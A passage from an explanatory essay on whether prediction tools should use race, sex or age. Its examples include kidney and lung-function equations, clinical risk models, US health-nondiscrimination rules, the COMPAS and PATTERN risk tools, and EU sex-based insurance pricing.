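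*Participatory Personalization in Classification* (Joren et al., 2023) describes systems that let each person decide at prediction time whether to reveal their attributes. Someone who reveals nothing gets a general model. In the simplest version, people can only accept or refuse a fully personalized model. In others, they can reveal any combination of attributes, or answer one question at a time and see how much the next answer should improve the prediction. The system removes questions whose answers wouldn't help people like them. On clinical prediction tasks, these systems performed better than standard personalized models for the groups that shared their data, while asking for less of it.

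The promised improvement is still an average, estimated from past patients. If the people who share their data differ from those who don't, it may not hold for the next person deciding whether to share. Refusing may also reveal something, for instance if most people who decline to state their HIV status are positive.

Both approaches also assume that people want an accurate prediction. Patients usually do, so they have no reason to lie about their sex or age, but loan applicants want a loan whatever their chance of repaying it. In the two-group example, everyone in A would prefer B's cut-off, even though applying it to them would not make the lender more accurate.

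The guarantees also conflict with equal opportunity. With a cut-off of 0.5 for everyone, the lender errs on 25.0% of group A and 28.8% of group B. The fair cut-offs raise these error rates to 25.3% and 29.1%, so they violate rationality for both groups. Ustun and coauthors would tell this lender to keep the single cut-off, which would leave the 14-point gap in place.

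## Fields that have used the attribute: medicine, sentencing and insurance

Doctors, prison officials and insurers have used race, sex or age in their formulas for decades, usually to predict more accurately rather than to make outcomes more equal. In the terms of the lending example, they include the group in the score $\eta(x,s)$ and use one cut-off for everybody. A fairness correction keeps the same scores but sets a separate cut-off for each group.

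These two uses can't be distinguished from the formula alone, because raising one group's scores by 16% has the same effect as lowering its cut-off by about 14%. When the attribute only improves the prediction, the last person approved from each group has the same true chance of a good outcome, but with cut-offs of 5/9 and 4/9 those chances differ. Arguments about race in medical formulas are therefore often about whether the scores are accurate.

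### The race term in kidney tests

Directly measuring how fast someone's kidneys filter blood takes hours, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys remove. A lower estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) means worse kidney function. *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* describes two widely used equations that had a race coefficient for Black patients. The older equation raised a Black patient's estimate by 21%, and its 2009 successor raised it by 16%. In the studies behind the equations, Black participants had better kidney function, when measured directly, than other people with the same creatinine level. Researchers attributed this difference to muscle mass, but had little evidence for that explanation.

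In the United States, patients can start collecting waiting time for a kidney transplant once their eGFR falls to 20. A 60-year-old man might have 3.5 milligrams of creatinine per decilitre of blood.

| Equation | eGFR if recorded as Black | eGFR if recorded as anything else |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 20.8 | 17.9 |
| 2021, without race | 19.2 | 19.2 |

The race term in the 2009 equation for estimating kidney function in effect lowered a Black patient's cut-off for a transplant from 20 to about 17.3. A patient whose estimate without that term fell between those values qualified only if the clinic had not recorded him as Black. Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, studied 1,658 Black adults with chronic kidney disease. The common estimates matched direct measurements poorly, and patients reached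 the transplant cut-off significantly sooner when the researchers left out the race term.

A task force of two American kidney organisations took up the question in 2020, and a new equation that drops race but keeps age and sex followed in September 2021. Inker and coauthors developed it and checked it against direct measurements in about 4,000 people. The old equation overestimated Black patients' kidney function by a median of 3.7 points, while the new one underestimates it by 3.6. For everyone else, the overestimate grew from 0.5 points to 3.9.

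So the new equation is about as inaccurate for Black patients as the old one, but it errs in the direction that leads to earlier diagnosis and treatment. In national survey data, it raised the estimated share of Black adults with chronic kidney disease and left the share among other adults similar or lower. A low estimate can also do harm, because doctors use the same number to set drug doses and to decide who may donate a kidney. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, made the estimates more accurate and narrowed the difference between the groups without using race. This suggests that race had partly been a proxy for a missing measurement.

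In June 2022, the US transplant network required race-neutral estimates of kidney function for new patients. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* points out that this did not help Black patients already on the waiting list, who might have joined it years earlier under a race-neutral equation. The network then told transplant centres to credit those patients with the waiting time they had lost. By March 2024, according to the Associated Press, more than 14,000 had received an average of two extra years of waiting time.

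*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* shows that this worked unevenly. Of 274 eligible Black patients at one centre, 109 gained time, with a mean of 2.7 years and a median of 1.7. Another 104 gained nothing because nobody could find the old laboratory results needed to prove their case. The remedy is the only clearly group-aware decision here, since centres had to look up who was Black to undo the effects of a formula that used race.

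### Lung function: how much of a gap is normal?

A lung test compares the air a person can blow out in one second with what a healthy person of the same age, sex and height would manage. From 2005, the American and European respiratory societies recommended reference values that also depended on race. They now recommend GLI-Global, a single standard for all races that came out in 2022 and gives four racial groups equal weight.

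Adibi and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed*, argue that the new standard still contains an assumption about race. Black Americans blow out less air on average than white Americans of the same age, sex and height. If that comes from pollution, dangerous jobs and poverty, a separate standard treats damage as normal. If it comes from body proportions, a common standard labels healthy people as ill. The two researchers measured where GLI-Global falls between these views:

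$$\phi=\frac{\text{new prediction}-\text{old prediction for Black people}}{\text{old prediction for white people}-\text{old prediction for Black people}}.$$

In a national survey of 9,878 adults, $\phi$ was about 62% for Black participants. Using GLI-Global therefore amounts to assuming that harmful surroundings caused about 62% of the gap. That figure results from averaging four groups equally, not from a medical judgment, and a different set of groups would have produced a different number.

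Suppose the old standards predicted 3.0 litres for a Black man and 3.5 for a white man of the same age and height. The new standards predict about 3.3 for both. A Black man who blows 2.6 litres drops from 87% of his predicted value to 79%, and a white man who blows 2.7 rises from 77% to 82%. Doctors who grade chronic lung disease use 80% as a boundary, so both men cross it, in opposite directions.

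In a 2024 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Diao and coauthors estimated the effects across the United States. Diagnoses of one broad type of breathing impairment would rise by 141% among Black people and fall by 69% among white people. Yearly disability payments would rise by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by about $0.5 billion for white veterans. The old and new standards predicted symptoms, later disease and death about equally well, so there was little reason to choose between them based on accuracy.

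A worse lung function result helps someone who wants treatment or compensation, but it can stop a person from becoming a firefighter. In 1974 Rossiter and Weill proposed multiplying Black workers' results by about 1.13 before comparing them with white standards. In 1978 US safety regulators required a race adjustment in their rules for workers exposed to cotton dust, to prevent employers from turning away healthy Black applicants. The same adjustment may have delayed treatment for Black patients by making their lungs appear healthier.

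One alternative to using race is to measure whatever it stands in for. *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025) describes a procedure in which researchers look for individual measurements that explain the differences between groups, build equations that use those measurements instead of race, and test the equations on people from another country. A natural candidate is trunk length, since two people of equal height can have different amounts of room for their lungs.

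### When removing race harms the people it should help

Removing race from the kidney and lung formulas brings Black patients more diagnoses, but removing it from other formulas brings them fewer. Zink and coauthors (2024) studied colorectal cancer among 77,836 adults, many of them poor and living in the American South. Family history of cancer, a standard warning sign, predicted cancer less well for Black participants, probably because clinics and families record it less reliably. A model without race underestimated Black participants' risk. Adding race improved the predictions and put more Black people in the high-risk group, which would be screened first.

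Coots and coauthors asked how much such improvements benefit patients. They took recommended models for heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer and averaged race out of them. The new risk estimates were substantially wrong for some racial groups, yet at least 95% of people would have received the same decision with or without race in the model. The others had risks close to the cut-off, where screening does about as much good as harm, so the wrong decision makes little difference to them. The same arithmetic applies in lending, where the first approvals a lender changes add almost no errors. Coots and coauthors warn that race could matter more when doctors have to ration treatment.

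Medical societies have mostly kept or removed race based on which choice would harm patients. Adibi and Sadatsafavi count revisions that removed race from the standard formulas for lung function, kidney function, heart disease and vaginal birth after a caesarean. Two societies kept race in their calculators for chest surgery and bone fractures because removing it would have made the predictions too inaccurate for patients who were already badly served. Seven key policy documents from medical societies cited no research from the main conferences on machine learning or algorithmic fairness, so doctors reached these positions largely independently of that research.

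Removing race from medical images may not be possible. Some AI models can identify a patient's race from a chest X-ray in which doctors see no sign of it.

### Groups that lose from sharing their attribute

Adding group membership as an input can make a real model perform worse for a particular group, which cannot happen with the best possible model. In *When Personalization Harms Performance*, Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022) looked for such cases in medicine by checking whether models met the guarantees of rationality and envy-freeness from Ustun's earlier work.

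Their opening example screens 1,152 people for sleep apnea, with and without age and sex.

| Group | People | Errors without age and sex | Errors with age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% |
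| Everyone | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% |

Women over 60 and young men would have been better off with a model that did not use age and sex, but a developer who checks only the last row will conclude that these attributes help. The usual cause is a model that adds a fixed number of points for being a woman and another fixed number for being young. If the correct adjustment for young women differs from the sum of those two numbers, the model cannot represent the difference, and fitting it leaves errors on young women in exchange for fewer errors elsewhere.

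Suriyakumar and colleagues found that on four of six clinical datasets, the standard kind of model significantly raised the error rate of at least one group. Training a separate model for each group sometimes fixed this, but sometimes made it worse because small groups supply little data. No technique they tried always worked, and they advise developers to check every group.

They also predicted deaths among 2,066 intensive-care patients with kidney injury. Adding race and sex cut the overall error rate by 1.4 percentage points but raised it by 2.7 points for Black men and 1.9 for men recorded as neither Black nor white. The second group's error rate would have been 5.6 points lower if they had claimed another race. These figures are rough because the test sample had only about 400 people in six groups. A hospital can easily avoid the added errors by using the general model for any group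 that does better with it, and it then doesn't need to ask those patients for their race to make the prediction.

### The US rule on clinical tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programmes that take federal money. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) added a regulation, 45 CFR § 92.210, on tools that support decisions about patients, whether software or paper flowcharts. It bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through these tools. It also requires hospitals and insurers to make "reasonable efforts" to find tools that use these characteristics as inputs and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them.

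Hospitals face a much looser rule than lenders, who may not put race into a credit score at all. A hospital may keep a tool that uses race if it manages the risk of discrimination. The HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025) gives the old kidney equation as an example. A hospital could switch to the new equation, or keep the old one and make sure that recording a patient as Black doesn't prevent that patient from getting a referral or a place on the transplant list. The letter adds that race is "more suspect" as an input than age, which is more likely to have a clinical purpose.

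The duty to search covers only inputs that measure the characteristic, so a search would miss an X-ray model that infers race from the images. The general ban still applies to that model.

The regulation was still in force in mid-2026. A federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule in October 2025, but HHS's notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists only provisions on gender identity, not § 92.210. The American College of Radiology observed in 2025 that the department had removed several compliance resources from its website and reorganised, which left its intentions about enforcement unclear.

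In July 2026, HHS ended liability for disparate impact under Title VI, the separate statute on race discrimination by recipients of federal money. LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit care providers, notes that this change applies only to Title VI. The change would do little to protect a race-adjusted formula anyway, because such a formula treats patients differently by race openly and on purpose. HHS also deleted a provision that had let recipients give race special consideration to reach groups they served badly. A hospital that wanted to use Zink and coauthors' model to screen more Black patients now has less legal support for doing so.

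### Sex in sentencing and prison

In 2013 Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting, and a judge sentenced him to six years in prison. The judge had seen that COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, rated him high-risk. Loomis appealed, partly because the tool took his sex into account.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It held that using sex promoted accuracy and had no discriminatory purpose, and that Loomis had not shown that his sex affected the sentence. Nyarko, Goel and Sommers, in *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*, stress that the court considered only his right to due process and left open whether the practice violates equal protection. The court also required written warnings about the tool's limits and barred judges from using a score to decide whether to imprison someone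 or for how long. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

Loomis said COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared each man's result with those of other men. The first approach raises men's scores because men reoffend more often. The second puts equal shares of men and women in the top tenth, much as race-norming did with job seekers, so a woman can receive the same score as a man who is considerably more likely to reoffend. The court's argument from accuracy supports the first approach but not really the second. In Florida data that Corbett-Davies and Goel analysed in 2018, fewer than half of the women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men.

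Federal prisons avoid this problem by using separate scales for men and women. The First Step Act of 2018 required the Justice Department to assess every prisoner's risk, and the department built a tool called PATTERN. For each sex, it has one scale for any reoffending and another for violent reoffending. The same fact, such as a prisoner's age, can earn different numbers of points for men and women, and the boundaries between risk levels differ too. Prisoners rated minimum or low risk can generally use the credits they earn in prison programmes to leave earlier.

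Since more than nine in ten federal prisoners are men, a single scale would mostly reflect how men behave and would probably keep some women in prison longer. PATTERN has no separate scales by race, although the department's own review found that it overestimated reoffending among many Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners. Separate scales might correct those errors in the same way, but they would have to survive strict scrutiny. Even for sex, federal policy is inconsistent. Congress told the commission that writes the sentencing guidelines to keep them entirely neutral as to sex, but a prisoner's sex can still affect when the sentence ends through its use in PATTERN.

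### Sex-based insurance premiums in Europe

An insurer has an unusually direct reason to set prices by sex. If the average young man's accidents cost it €1,500 a year and the average young woman's €900, an insurer with equal numbers of both breaks even by charging everyone €1,200. A rival that charges women €950 will take its female customers, who cost less to insure.

A 2004 EU directive banned sex-based premiums but let member states make exceptions where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor. The Belgian consumer group Test-Achats challenged the exception, and in 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck it down for new contracts from 21 December 2012. The court objected that an exception with no end date defeated the directive's aim of equal premiums for men and women, though it didn't dispute the statistics. Insurers may still use factors that affect risk in their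 own right, such as the power of a car's engine, even if more men than women drive powerful cars.

British insurers had predicted that the ban would raise premiums for young women drivers by about a quarter. In 2017 the *Guardian* reported figures from the comparison site Confused.com showing that men were paying about £100 a year more than women, a larger gap than before the ban. These averages can't show whether insurers found proxies for sex, because men also drive further, own more expensive cars and have worse driving records.

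Stephen McDonald, an economist at Newcastle University, looked for proxies more directly by comparing quotes for drivers with different occupations. He found signs that, after the ban, young drivers in male-dominated jobs had become relatively more expensive to insure. This fits the hiring example with hair length, except that here the inference about sex comes from insurers rather than from a fairness constraint. Those who lose out include women in mostly male trades, who can now pay more because their jobs suggest that they are men.

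Pension providers can respond to a ban on pricing by sex in another way. Finkelstein and coauthors simulated such a ban in the British market for annuities, which pay a fixed income until death and so cost more to provide for women, who live longer on average. They found that insurers could offer a range of contracts that appealed to people with different life expectancies, which could halve the amount of money the ban shifted from men to women.

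Some car insurers replaced the attribute with a better measurement. One British policy, Drive Like a Girl, was open to both sexes and set its price using a box that recorded how the customer drove. Like cystatin C in kidney tests, the box reduces the need for the attribute by measuring something closer to the outcome, although it collects far more information about a person's life than a question about their sex would.

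### Which uses people accept

Across these fields, using age meets the least objection and using race the most. The Affordable Care Act, for example, bans health insurers from charging by sex but lets them charge older adults up to three times as much as younger ones. Everyone who lives long enough passes through each age group, so most people eventually pay the higher price. Sex is still used where officials can point to a large difference in behaviour or biology. Race is still used mainly in medicine, where its use requires evidence that patients from the disadvantaged group would be worse off without it.

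Nearly all the lasting uses of the attribute are predictive. The cotton-dust rule and the returned waiting time aimed at fairer outcomes, but their defenders could describe both as correcting an inaccurate measurement. A lender whose scores are already accurate in both groups can't defend separate cut-offs that way.

In 2020, Nyarko and colleagues tested how firmly people hold these views by asking a representative sample of 1,009 Americans about tools that help judges decide whom to release before trial. With no further information, 90% preferred a tool that ignored race and 65% preferred one that ignored gender. Other participants first read a short passage explaining that police often arrest Black men for minor offences. A past arrest is therefore weaker evidence that a Black defendant is a danger to the public, and a tool that ignores race will exaggerate that danger. A similar passage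 explained that women commit less violent crime. After reading these passages, people on average no longer had a statistically clear preference for tools that ignored race or gender. The effect was about the same size among 209 computer scientists and 249 practising lawyers.

Another group saw release rates instead of a written argument. A blind tool would release half of all defendants, while a tool that used race would release anywhere from 30% to 70% of Black defendants, with the share of white defendants released falling as the Black share rose. Support for using race grew with the number of Black defendants released, but it never reached the level seen among participants who read the argument. Those who favoured the race-specific tool after reading the argument mostly said that it would predict better, and hardly any mentioned release rates. Nyarko and colleagues suspect that the written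 examples were easier to relate to. It may also be that people accept using race to correct a misleading score but are much less willing to accept using it to reach a target.

The passages gave only one side, and one stated outright that a blind tool discriminates by race, so the experiment shows that a good argument can persuade people who have just read it. To keep the choice simple, the researchers also didn't tell participants how many more crimes either tool would lead to, which a real legislature would ask about first.
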